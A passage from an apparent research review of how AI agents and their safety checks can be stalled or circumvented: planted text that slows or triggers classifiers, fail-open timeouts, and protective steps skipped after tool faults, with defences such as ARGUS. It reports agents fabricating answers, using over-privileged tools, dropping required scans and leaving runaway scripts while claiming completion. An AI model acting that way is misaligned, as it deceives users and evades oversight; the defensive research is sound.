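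The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against three versions of the program, from strict to relaxed, and each version stopped every attack. In 25 live attacks, the program stopped 23 before the next model call, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two. The recorded attacks could not react to the defence, so the researchers also built sequences to avoid triggering the growth check, but the other limits caught them. The most expensive sequence cost $0.105, exceeding the $0.10 limit, because the program counts a call's cost only after making it.

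False alarms depended heavily on the type of limit. The growth check interrupted 2 of 1,050 harmless runs (0.19%). The standard limit on tool calls allowed five rounds of tool use in a row, so it stopped all 60 legitimate tasks of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth round. A revised rule that counted rounds only if the history was also growing unusually interrupted none of the 60, and the program still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. The spending limit still interrupted 7 of the 60.

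A fixed budget can be especially wasteful when it stops an agent near the end of a task. In another test, agents with a limit of $0.10 finished 13 of 24 long tasks. The limit interrupted nine others after the agent had completed nine of its ten milestones, so the owner had paid for most of the work without getting a result.

Raising the limit would let longer legitimate tasks finish but give an attacker more to waste. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found that caps on tokens and tool calls limited the waste from their attack without reliably stopping it, since the attack used up most of whatever the cap allowed. If an owner permits 5,000 tokens per query because a few legitimate queries need that many, an attacker can still make an 87-token query use 57 times as many tokens as it should.

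A spending limit is also a recovery mechanism that an attacker can trigger on purpose, since using up an agent's budget is enough to stop it. If all tasks share a budget, one poisoned page could stop everyone's work. Separate budgets for each task would confine the damage to the tasks that touch the attacker's content.

Few developers of tools for the Model Context Protocol provide such limits. Zhang, Xia and colleagues read all the code of 95 randomly chosen public projects and found some safeguard of this type in 17, only one of which limited cost. They reported the problem to the maintainers of the protocol's Python software, who closed the report, saying that the application running the agent should control what goes back to the model. That is reasonable, because only that application has access to both the task and the budget, but it means each application's developers have to add the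 limits themselves.

### Tests the agent cannot rewrite

A limit ends a run but doesn't show whether the task is complete. To check that, the owner needs an outside test that neither the agent nor an attacker can change. Xu and colleagues suggest two measures, which they did not test. One is a separate, isolated program that checks the agent's progress against objective criteria. The other is tracking where text comes from, so that the agent gives a web page less weight than the owner's instructions when it judges its progress.

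Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested something similar to the first. Their agents began with the usual $0.10 and received more, up to a total of $0.16, when a program outside the model verified certain milestones. Claims by the model or its tools could not release any money. These agents finished 22 of the 24 long tasks, compared with 13 under the fixed budget. But they also had up to 60% more to spend, so without a comparison against a fixed budget of $0.16, the experiment does not show whether verifying the milestones helped.

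*Agents of Chaos* gives a good reason to keep such a test out of the agent's reach. Its agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, so a conversation could lead them to change any stopping rule stored there. In a public argument, the agent Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to block incoming messages, so its decision to stop had no effect.

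An outside test should also examine the machine, not just the agent's report. When someone asked Ash to check for changed files until nothing was changing, it sensibly stopped after about three minutes. But when the request involved a file that each check would alter, Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. It could explain why running many such scripts would waste resources, yet it left these two running and offered to build a larger version. A limit on Ash's own steps would not have stopped the scripts, because they could run without Ash. The owner would also have needed to set a time limit on the scripts.

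## Safety checks made to block or time out

A safety check controls which actions an agent may take, unlike step limits and outside tests, which control how long it works. The agent has to wait for the check's result before each action, so an attacker can stop an agent that is otherwise working normally by making the check reject everything or take minutes to finish.

These checks increasingly replace human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that, on several plans, a classifier would review the coding agent's tool calls, so users no longer had to approve each one.

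### Why the whole agent depends on the check

If a check wrongly blocks 1% of actions at random, and one wrong block is enough to ruin a task, a task of 30 actions succeeds with a probability of 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The check would ruin about a quarter of such tasks even without an attacker, and an attacker who can cause wrong blocks on purpose could ruin them all.

How long a safety check takes depends on how it decides. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how much time several checks added to harmless tasks in a simulator.

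| How the check decides | Time added per task |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules compare the action with forbidden patterns | Practically none |
| A model trained for the purpose gives each verdict in one call | 0.12–0.60 seconds |
| A language model reasons about the action or the scene | 7.6–22.8 seconds |

Developers accept slower, model-based checks because harm often depends on context. A simple rule can block every file deletion, but it can't separate the deletions a user asked for from the ones they didn't. To do that, a language model has to read the conversation and often the pages and files the agent has fetched, some of which an attacker may have written. How long the model reasons also depends on what it reads, whereas a simple rule takes about the same time whatever the page contains.

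### Filters that block legitimate requests

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) examines safety filters that reject harmless requests. Most research on these filters focuses on harmful requests that get through.

In the main version of the attack, the attacker adds a short piece of text to each of the victim's requests, which makes the filter classify the whole request as unsafe. To do this, the attacker must change the template that the victim's software uses to format requests, perhaps by exploiting a software flaw or persuading the victim to install a malicious template. Other versions require tampering with the model's training data. The table shows how often the attacks blocked legitimate requests, with ranges where the researchers tried several settings. Llama Guard 3 is a separate filter, while the GPT models refuse requests themselves.

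| What the attacker can do | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the victim's requests and inspect the filter's internals | 81.8–98.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Change the requests and only query the model | 51.3–86.6% | 15.5–52.7% | 12.0–15.5% |
| Tamper with the model's training data | Not tested | 57.4% | 2.3% |
| Tamper with the training data and change the requests | Not tested | 77.8% | 12.5% |

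Later versions of Llama Guard were easier to trigger. Across the settings where the attacker could inspect the filter, the average blocking rate rose from about 76% for the first version to 93% for the third. Developers had presumably concentrated on catching more harmful requests, and a filter that flags requests more readily is also easier for an attacker to trigger.

The attack's danger is limited because it requires the ability to rewrite files on the victim's computer. Someone with that access can usually do worse than cause refusals, although refusals are harder to trace than a crash. The victim can also end the attack by finding and deleting the added text.

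Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences against the attacker with full knowledge of the filter. One makes random changes to the request before the filter reads it, and the other adds protective text. Both lowered the attack's success rate but made the filter much less accurate. Even without an attack, it caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and rejected more than 10% of harmless ones.

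Later attacks required less access. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that look up documents and pass them to a language model along with the user's question. The attacker didn't alter the user's request and only had to plant text in a source that the system searched, such as a public web page. When the system retrieved the planted text, the model refused to answer the question.

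When the attacker knew nothing about the search system, the planted text stopped GPT-4 from answering 79% of the targeted questions in one collection and about 25% in two others. Suo and colleagues had first removed the questions the system could not answer anyway, so the planted text accounts for these refusals. However, the attacker had to know the questions in advance. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at ignoring an irrelevant document.

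Criminals and spies now also try to provoke refusals, to keep AI scanners from detecting malicious code. The security company ESET found a script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. It contained text meant to make an AI scanner refuse to read further before it reached the malicious code. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes a similar attempt in spyware.

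ESET does not report that the trick fooled a scanner. Its success would depend on how the surrounding system handles a refusal. If the system treats a file as clean unless the scanner objects, a refusal lets the malware through. ESET recommends that a missing answer trigger further checks and that no model have sole authority to declare code safe.

### Text that slows a check down

An attacker can stall an agent by prolonging its safety check, even if the check eventually gives the right answer, because the agent has to wait for it. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that text fetched by an agent can make a model-based check reason far longer than normal.

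The attacker can publish a web page, contribute to a public code repository or send a message, then must wait for an agent to read it. The attacker cannot see the check's instructions, choose the user's task or send the agent to a particular page. The attacker also needs a similar check to practise on, and several are freely available.

The researchers prepared the text on one open model and tested it on eight models in all. It made their reasoning 13 to 63 times as long. Six older methods of slowing language models lengthened the reasoning by at most 20%, so a developer who had tested only those would have thought the check was safe. The eight models included Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are older or smaller than the best models of late 2026.

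In a coding agent that used one model both to propose each action and to rate its risk, a check normally took about 9 seconds. Zhou and colleagues estimate that planted text could raise the total checking time for a 15-action task from 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes. The text stays in the repository, so it would also slow down other developers' agents. The time estimate may rest on very few tasks, since the paper mentions 20 but its results summary gives a count of only three for each version of the attack.

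The planted text also distorted the agent's risk ratings, so it can cause wrongful blocking as well as delay. The coding agent rated none of its actions high-risk under normal conditions, but under attack it rated some legitimate actions medium- or high-risk, which could have blocked them.

### What happens when time runs out

The obvious remedy is a time limit, but the developer then has to decide whether to allow or block the action when the limit expires. Zhou and colleagues tested both options with a web agent using GPT-4o-mini. They built a small online shop, gave the agent ten tasks such as searching for products and checking out, and had a separate model check each action. They ran the tasks without an attack, then with planted text and no time limit, and finally with planted text and a 30-second limit under each option.

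| Condition | Tasks completed | Average time per step | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.28 seconds | 0 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.28 seconds | 5 |
| Attack, allow on timeout | 6 of 10 | 22.30 seconds | 17 |
| Attack, block on timeout | 3 of 10 | 57.51 seconds | 34 |

Without a limit, the agent was slow but still completed four tasks. The checkout task slowed down the most. Its check took about 22 minutes in total, compared with about 10 seconds normally.

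The fail-closed limit blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions, and the agent completed only three tasks. Blocking them protected the user from unreviewed actions but let the attacker cause the denial of service that the limit was supposed to prevent.

With the fail-open limit, the agent completed six tasks, one more than without an attack, but 17 checks timed out and the agent acted without a verdict. In the checkout task, 10 of the 11 checks timed out, and the agent entered payment details and placed the order without review. Nobody lost money, because the shop was a test site and the task was to buy something. An operator who counted only completed tasks would have thought the agent was doing well.

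Ten tasks are too few to compare the completion rates. Two agents that each complete 40% of such tasks on average would differ by two or more tasks in a ten-task test about half the time, so the drop from five to three and the rise to six could both easily be chance. The timeouts are much stronger evidence, since there were none without the attack.

The paper reports that steps took 57.51 seconds on average under a 30-second limit and that five timeouts occurred in the condition without a limit. It explains neither result, so the exact timings are uncertain.

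Fail-open limits have another problem that could not show up in ten harmless shopping tasks. Accidental timeouts probably occur on harmless pages, but an attacker can write pages that make the check time out. Suppose one page in 1,000 is hostile, and the check times out on half of the hostile pages but on one in 1,000 of the others. A third of all timeouts then occur on hostile pages, so the limit removes the check where the agent is most likely to need it.

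Zhou and colleagues saw a sign of this in a multi-agent system, where a check that had used up its allowance let through malicious content it would normally have blocked. They do not report how often this happened, and elsewhere they describe it as a plausible consequence of failing open.

### Other agents that share the check

Companies often share one safety check among many agents because the reasoning model it uses is expensive to keep running. If the check handles one request at a time, a slow request delays all the requests behind it, a problem called *head-of-line blocking*.

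Zhou and colleagues tested a system in which a supervisor agent gave work to four others that shared one safety check. Only one of the four read the planted text. That agent occupied the check for more than 12 minutes, while the others waited 113 to 146 seconds and the system's throughput fell by 23.3%. None of the pages or messages the waiting agents had read were hostile, so inspecting them would not have revealed the cause. Waymo's cars similarly depended on a shared group of remote staff.

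A single document can also trigger several slow checks. In another arrangement, one agent passed a document to three specialists, and each handover needed its own check. A desktop agent in the study checked three things before every action: whether it was acting on the right object, whether the action was allowed, and whether the result would be safe. All three checks read the same text, so an attacker could use that text to slow down each of them.

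### Remedies, tested and untested

The surest way to prevent delay is to use a check that takes the same time whatever it reads. Simple rules come close to this, as do some models. The desktop agent's checks ran on a model that its developers had trained to give short answers, and the planted text alone did not slow it much. Zhou and colleagues raised the time per action from 12.4 to 178.6 seconds only by forcing the model to keep writing after it would normally have stopped. Under their threat model, the attacker can't change how the check runs, so on balance this result supports training models to give short answers.

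Fast checks that use a fixed amount of computation protect against delay, but they can still miss harm or block harmless requests. Rules miss harm that depends on context. Llama Guard returns a verdict in well under a second, but Zhang and colleagues made it reject as many as 98.9% of harmless requests.

Zhou and colleagues tested or assessed three other remedies:

- A filter for malicious text, placed in front of the check, gave the planted text less than a 0.1% probability of being an attack, because it read like ordinary prose.
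- A cap on the length of the check's reasoning had the same problem as a time limit, since the developer still had to decide what happens when the model reaches the cap without a verdict.
- A more capable model, they argue, makes things worse because it follows the planted text more faithfully. Their evidence for this is mixed. In the web test, GPT-4o-mini slowed down 27.6 times and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 only 6.9 times.

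They did not test giving each agent its own share of the check's capacity. Separate shares should protect agents that use the same check as a victim but have not read the planted text. They would not have helped the three specialists, who all received the same document, and they cost more because some capacity goes unused.

Another untested possibility is to choose the fallback according to how much harm an action could do and whether it can be reversed. An agent whose check has timed out could still save a draft, but not send it. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) describes a system that blocks high-risk actions when a check takes too long, while lower-risk ones may go ahead if the system logs them and alerts someone. After repeated timeouts, the whole system switches to a restricted mode. The researchers built a prototype to demonstrate the design, but did not attack it.

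Such a rule needs a reliable way to sort actions by risk without relying on the check that has just failed. A fixed list would work for common actions, but some actions are hard to classify. For example, deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, but the list may not show whether one exists.

Chepuri and Srivastava block a robot's ordinary actions when a safety check fails, even if the cause is an expired mission or an error in the checking program. Emergency actions authorised in advance follow a separate policy, so a failed check doesn't also prevent the robot from making itself safe. The researchers also warn against the simple mistake of letting the robot carry out the language model's raw command when the checking program crashes.

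An attacker can halt agents by blocking a safety check that fails closed. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes a system in which agents stop acting if they lose contact for too long with the server that confirms their current rules. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who keeps the connection down could halt every agent in the affected area, and recommends backup servers that agents can reach by other routes.

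An agent can also hand the decision to a person. That works for occasional failures, but frequent ones could produce more requests than a person can handle. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 needed no review because they stayed inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. In three of those seven cases, Codex stopped to ask the user.

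If that reviewer failed and every request went to people, they would have to answer 720 requests instead of three. According to Trębacz and colleagues, frequent requests lead some people to approve actions they don't understand, and others to turn the protections off. An attacker who disables an automatic check could therefore leave approval to people who review requests carelessly.

The sandbox itself helps by reducing how often the agent needs a safety check. A slow reviewer would have delayed only 7.2% of these actions, whereas the agent in the shopping test had to wait for a check at every step. A sandbox helps less with tasks like shopping, which take place mostly on other people's websites.

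### What current products do without a verdict

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, as of November 2026, describes a mostly fail-closed system. Read-only actions and most file edits in the user's working folder skip the classifier, so the agent can still do some work while the classifier is unavailable. What happens in other cases depends on what went wrong.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
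| The classifier times out, fails or returns an unreadable answer | Claude Code denies the action, and the agent can often try again |
| Anthropic's server gives no verdict for ten responses in a row | Claude Code can end the agent's turn |
| The classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total | Claude Code asks the user to approve actions, or continues without the blocked action if nobody is there to ask |
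| The classifier is unavailable to review a helper agent's finished work | The main agent receives the report with a note to verify the work before acting on it |

The last response fails open with a warning. This is less risky than letting an unreviewed action through, because the classifier has already reviewed the helper's individual actions and the main agent's next actions also need approval. But the warning's effect depends on how much weight a language model gives it.

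Anthropic also describes a case in which one safety filter disables another. If earlier material in the conversation triggers a separate filter, that filter refuses the classifier's request and Claude Code denies the action. Retrying doesn't help, because the same material triggers the filter again. Claude Code tells the agent that the refusal is not a judgment about the action. The user can approve actions by hand or start a new conversation.

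An attacker would have trouble causing this with a poisoned web page, at least when Claude Code itself sends the request to the classifier. Anthropic removes tool responses from those requests, so the classifier never reads the page directly. This should also make it harder to slow the classifier down with planted text. Zhou and colleagues describe Claude Code's check as part of the agent's own model, like the one in their coding test. Anthropic's documentation describes a separate classifier, so the result of that test may not apply to Claude Code.

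OpenAI's *Auto-review* (Codex documentation, May 2026) distinguishes timeouts from denials. After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by another route. It interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. This message is correct, but operators should still treat a cluster of timeouts as a possible attack.

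The documentation does not specify whether an action can proceed after a timeout. A third-party copy of an OpenAI code change, *Add guardian approval MVP*, indicates that the first version blocked the action if the review timed out, returned a malformed answer or hit any other error.

Codex typically includes relevant tool responses in the material it sends to its reviewer, while Claude Code's own classifier requests leave them out. This lets the reviewer judge an action against what the agent has read, but it can also expose the reviewer to text from a hostile page. In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from three kinds of simulated prompt injection. Their published results cover wrong verdicts but not attempts to delay the reviewer.

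## Agents that skip protections when a tool fails

The reviewers in Codex and Claude Code run separately from the agent and can block its actions. Other protections are steps that the agent must perform itself, such as backing up a file before editing it or scanning a report before sending it to another company. If the tool for such a step fails, the agent can stop, look for another way to protect the file, or continue without protection. An attacker who can make the tool fail may therefore get the agent to skip the protection without giving it any instructions.

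### False answers after ordinary faults

Agents handle many failures badly even without an attack. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 mistakes from recorded agent runs. The agents recovered unaided from 54.8% of their mistakes in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults into agents' tools to see how the agents would respond. The agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks, each with another route to the answer. The faults included timeouts, refused access, locked databases and incomplete data. The table shows how 2,100 runs ended.

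| Model | False answer | Honest failure | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

An agent fails honestly here if it reports the problem or gives no result. A false answer usually does more harm, because the user has no reason to doubt it. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. A high recovery rate does not guarantee honest failures. Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but gave false answers more than three times as often.

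Incomplete data led to false answers in 38.3% of runs, more than any other fault. That figure is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in about a quarter of the runs where it occurred, for instance when the response already had only one row. When a tool refused access, agents gave false answers in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%.

Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying problem *silent ingestion*: the agent accepts faulty data as valid the first time it receives them and bases its answer on them. When data were incomplete or garbled, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 91% of runs. Repeating it would have returned faulty data again, so the agent had to detect the problem from the content. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) had found similar behavior in older models, which often relied on the response to a call they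 had made with the wrong values.

To check that the tool's response caused the false answers, Kaynar and colleagues put a fault at the same point in each task and varied only what the tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a plain refusal. Developers could therefore make tools return an error whenever a result is incomplete, or at least state how many rows the agent should have received.

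### Checking the answer against the tools' output

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor. After an error appears, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watches the agent and can send it corrections. When the agent submits its final answer, ordinary code checks whether the values in it appear in any tool response, and recalculates sums, averages and counts. The model then checks only whether the agent answered a different question from the user's. If the answer fails a check, the agent can revise it once.

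The code matters because language models are poor at detecting made-up answers. An early version of the monitor relied on a model's assessment and rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

The finished monitor raised correct recoveries from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut false answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. With Claude Haiku, it reduced false answers by 6.9 percentage points but also reduced correct ones by 5.7 points. The monitor helped least with incomplete data, where false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. No error message appears in these cases, so the monitor never stepped in during 224 of 324 runs. A total calculated from half the rows also passes the code's check, because it matches the rows the agent received.

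Simply instructing the agent never to invent values reduced false answers to 13.7% overall, but it also failed to help when data was incomplete. Letting the agent reason in writing before it acts seems to help. Without this reasoning, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while correct answers stayed level.

### How the agent receives the error

Even when an error message is clear, the agent must choose how to respond. It should repeat a call that failed because of a brief outage, correct a call that contained a wrong value, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether this choice depends on where the error appears in the conversation, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

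Software normally passes the error to the model as a tool response. When errors arrived this way, five of the first six models retried the call after a brief outage in at most 37% of cases. Most models made better choices when the software restated the error in a note from the system running the tools and added a sentence of guidance, for example that a retry should succeed.

The note could also do harm. When the software deleted the failed call from the conversation and left only the note, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after only 2% of errors it could not fix, down from 95%. When the software kept the failed call and put the note in a new user message, the model stopped every time. The wording was identical in both versions, so the structure of the conversation caused the difference.

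Woo and colleagues built the better version into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, it raised the success rate after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion. On another benchmark it made no measurable difference. The software identifies errors by their wording. It gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9%, and none for the rest.

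Another test of the note used a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the note, Qwen3-8B wrote a results file with invented contents in 33% of runs, and Qwen3-32B did so in 50%. With the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. Six tasks per model is a small sample, but both models improved.

Encouraging retries has its own risk. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that retries may pay twice. Woo and colleagues recommend giving retry guidance only for calls that are safe to repeat. The guidance also assumes that the error is genuine, which an attacker could exploit by sending false fault reports.

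### Turning to a more powerful tool

Recovery can also weaken security. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's correct recoveries from refused access rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The refusal in the experiment was an injected fault, so changing the permissions was a correct recovery. On a company's computer, someone may have restricted the file on purpose, and an agent that changed the permissions would remove a protection.

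Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often agents use more powerful tools than they need. In one of their 544 scenarios, the agent has to change an employee's manager. Three tools do this through the usual personnel systems, with validation and an audit log. Three others can also make the change but have excessive power, such as one that writes directly to the database and skips the validation. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error.

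The share of scenarios in which agents used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. Tool failures caused much of this early use. Of the 53 scenarios in which GPT-5.2 did this, it chose a powerful tool first in five, after one failure in 13, and after two failures in 35.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios with and without tool failures on three small models. Qwen3-8B chose a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios when there were no failures, and turned to one too early in 56.6% when there were. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B went from 6.1% to 63.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B did not change.

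Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. A second call to any of these tools would have worked. Stopping early was safe, but the model completed only 19.9% of the tasks, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the work would have succeeded.

Developers can reduce the problem without retraining the model. Parkinson and colleagues labelled each tool with its level of power. On most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the agent had tried every ordinary tool once. Agents did better when they were also told to retry at the same level before using a more powerful tool. With both changes, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

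Ordinary safety training is less useful here. Yang and colleagues trained two models with a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, and one of them became more likely to choose a powerful tool. Training aimed at this habit cut the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose such tools from 64.9% to 27.0%.

### A report that leaves without a scan

In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the tool that fails is a protection. Suppose a company asks an agent to upload a report to an outside service. The agent's instructions require it to first scan the report for confidential information and then check that it has authorisation. The scanner returns an error. The agent could use another scanner or tell the user that it cannot continue, but the upload tool still works, so it uploads the report unscanned. The user sees that the upload succeeded and has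 no reason to ask about the scan.

Ma and colleagues call this a *workflow security downgrade*. In effect, the agent treats the scan as a fail-open check, although nobody designed it that way.

The attacker in the study can only make a protective service fail temporarily. They cannot change the user's request, the agent's instructions or the tools, or forge a scan result. Such failures can be easy to cause when applications share resources. If several applications share one request quota for a scanning service, someone who controls one of them could use it up while the upload service keeps working. A filter for malicious text would not catch this attack, because the agent receives only a genuine error message.

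The attack works only if the agent is responsible for the scan. An upload service that refused every unscanned file would not have this weakness, but an attacker could still block uploads by disabling the scanner, as in the attacks that make safety checks time out.

### Separating the attack from carelessness

Ma and colleagues tested seven models on 12 tasks involving file changes, uploads and database queries. File changes required a copy of the original file, uploads required a scan and authorisation, and queries required a check of access rights. Each model did each task three times without faults, three times with random faults and three times with faults targeted at the protective service, for 756 runs in total. The researchers judged protection by what happened to the files, uploads and queries, since an agent's own account could be wrong.

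| Result | No faults | Random faults | Targeted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended normally | 251 | 247 | 249 |
| Protection lost after a fault | Not applicable | 9 (3.6%) | 41 (16.5%) |
| Protection missing for any reason | 33.5% | 37.2% | 49.4% |

The agents dropped a protection after a fault in 50 runs and still completed the requested task in 39 of them. Anyone measuring only task completion would have counted those 39 runs as successes.

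The last row shows that, without any attack, the agents skipped a required protection in a third of the runs where every tool worked. The attack therefore explains only part of the 49.4%. Of the 123 unprotected runs with targeted faults, 41 lost their protection after a fault. The other 82 make up 32.9% of all the runs in that group, almost exactly the rate without faults. The attack thus added about 16 percentage points to a failure rate that was already about 33%.

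The gap between targeted and random faults is harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues note that part of the gap arises because agents did not encounter the two kinds equally often. A targeted fault is therefore not necessarily four or five times as likely to cause a loss once an agent runs into it. Still, the figures suggest that testing with random faults, as engineers often do to prepare for accidents, would miss much of the harm an attacker could cause.

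Three models account for nearly all of the average effect. Compared with runs without faults, targeted faults raised the share of unprotected runs by 58.3 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 27.8 for GPT-4o mini and 22.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other four showed no clear increase, but for different reasons. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 runs with targeted faults. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but only because it had skipped the protection from the start in 25 of 36 runs. It completed no task with its protections intact.

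Most of these models were far from the best available by late 2026. The three OpenAI models date from 2024 and 2025, several generations before GPT-6.2 Astra, the frontier model announced in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Newer models may follow multi-step instructions more carefully, which would lower the 33.5% figure in particular. But both DeepSeek models date from 2026 and only one resisted the attack, so recent models are not necessarily resistant.

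### Telling the agent that the protection failed

An agent might drop a protection because the error was unclear or because it mistook the failure for a success. Ma and colleagues examined this in another 1,296 runs with four of the models.

In Ma and colleagues' tests, the wording of the status made little difference. Agents dropped protections in 43 of 143 runs when the tool reported a failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete result, and 48 of 142 when the result was unknown. Ma and colleagues did not vary the position of the error, so their result is compatible with Woo and colleagues' finding that position changes what a model does next.

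In some runs, the agent could check digitally signed evidence of whether the protection was in place, but this did not reliably help either. In 68 runs, the agent received valid evidence that the protection was missing and continued anyway. Every loss followed a new response from the model after the failure, so the agents were not just carrying out calls they had already scheduled when the error arrived.

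DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped protections more often as the number of possible service failures rose, from 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once to 16 when it could fail twice and 20 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend, dropping them in 13, 10 and 11 runs. In its runs with up to three failures, every loss of protection followed the first failure, so later failures had little chance to cause more.

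### How ARGUS keeps the protection in place

Because telling the agent about a missing protection was not enough, Ma and colleagues built ARGUS, a system that enforces protections from outside the model. It lets the agent change its plan but not the conditions a sensitive action must meet.

The operator first writes duties, each attached to an effect rather than to a step in a procedure. The duty for the report is that no file may leave the company without a successful scan and valid authorisation, whichever tools do the scanning and uploading. If the agent abandons its original procedure and finds another upload tool, the duty still applies because the new tool has the same effect.

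ARGUS then records which duties the agent has met. A scan must succeed to count, and it counts only for one user, file, destination and version of the contents. ARGUS identifies the version by a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, so a scan stops counting if the agent edits the report afterwards.

In slightly simplified form, let *O(a, s)* be the set of duties that apply to action *a* when the system is in state *s*, and let *E* be the evidence collected so far. The duties still outstanding are

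*U = {o ∈ O(a, s) : E does not prove o in state s}*

and the action may go ahead only when *U* is empty. Suppose the agent has authorisation for the report but the scanner has failed. *U* then contains one duty, the scan. The agent keeps its authorisation and knows exactly what is missing, so it doesn't have to start again.

The agent can submit a new plan for a trial run before carrying it out. For files and uploads, ARGUS copies the relevant files and records into an isolated environment and goes through the plan there one action at a time. It rejects the plan if any action fails or has an outstanding duty. This catches steps in the wrong order. For example, if an agent edits a file before backing it up, it still ends with an edited file and a backup, but the original contents are lost. The trial run creates no real evidence, so a simulated scan cannot authorise a real upload.

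A plan that passes receives a single-use approval, valid only for the state in which ARGUS tested it. Because the report may change or the user may lose authorisation between the trial and the upload, ARGUS checks the plan again when the agent submits it, and checks the duties again just before each action takes effect. Tool calls outside any plan go through the same final check, so the agent cannot avoid it by skipping the trial run.

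### Blocking alone and blocking with guidance

Ma and colleagues compared three arrangements in 864 runs with four models. In half of the runs, a fault made the first three calls to the main protective service fail. The agents had no defence in the first arrangement. In the other two, ARGUS blocked any action that still had outstanding duties, with a general refusal in one and guidance on what was missing and how to recover in the other. All the agents had the same recovery tools, so the guidance did not give them new abilities.

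There were 97 losses of protection without the defence and none in the 576 runs with it. Some of the undefended agents looked very capable if judged only by task completion. When faults occurred, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 tasks, but only 19 with the protections intact. Qwen Plus completed 30 of 36, but only seven with the protections intact.

Blocking alone often left the work unfinished. When faults occurred, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance as well. Adding guidance raised DeepSeek Flash's completions from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. In one database task, the undefended agent ran its query after an incomplete check of access rights. Blocking stopped the query but also ended the task. With guidance, the agent used an equivalent check, ran the query on a restricted view of the data, and finished the task.

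The improvement is better supported for DeepSeek Flash than for GPT-4o mini. Matching runs of the same tasks gives an estimated gain of 30.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, but the range of uncertainty extends to zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly every task with blocking alone, so it had little room to improve, and Qwen Plus improved only slightly.

The trial run probably contributed little to these results. ARGUS accepted only 23 plans in the whole experiment, and the agents carried out 21 of them. Most of the benefit must have come from the check before each action and from telling the agent what was missing. A developer who wanted a simpler system could reasonably start with those two parts.

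### What the gate has to cover

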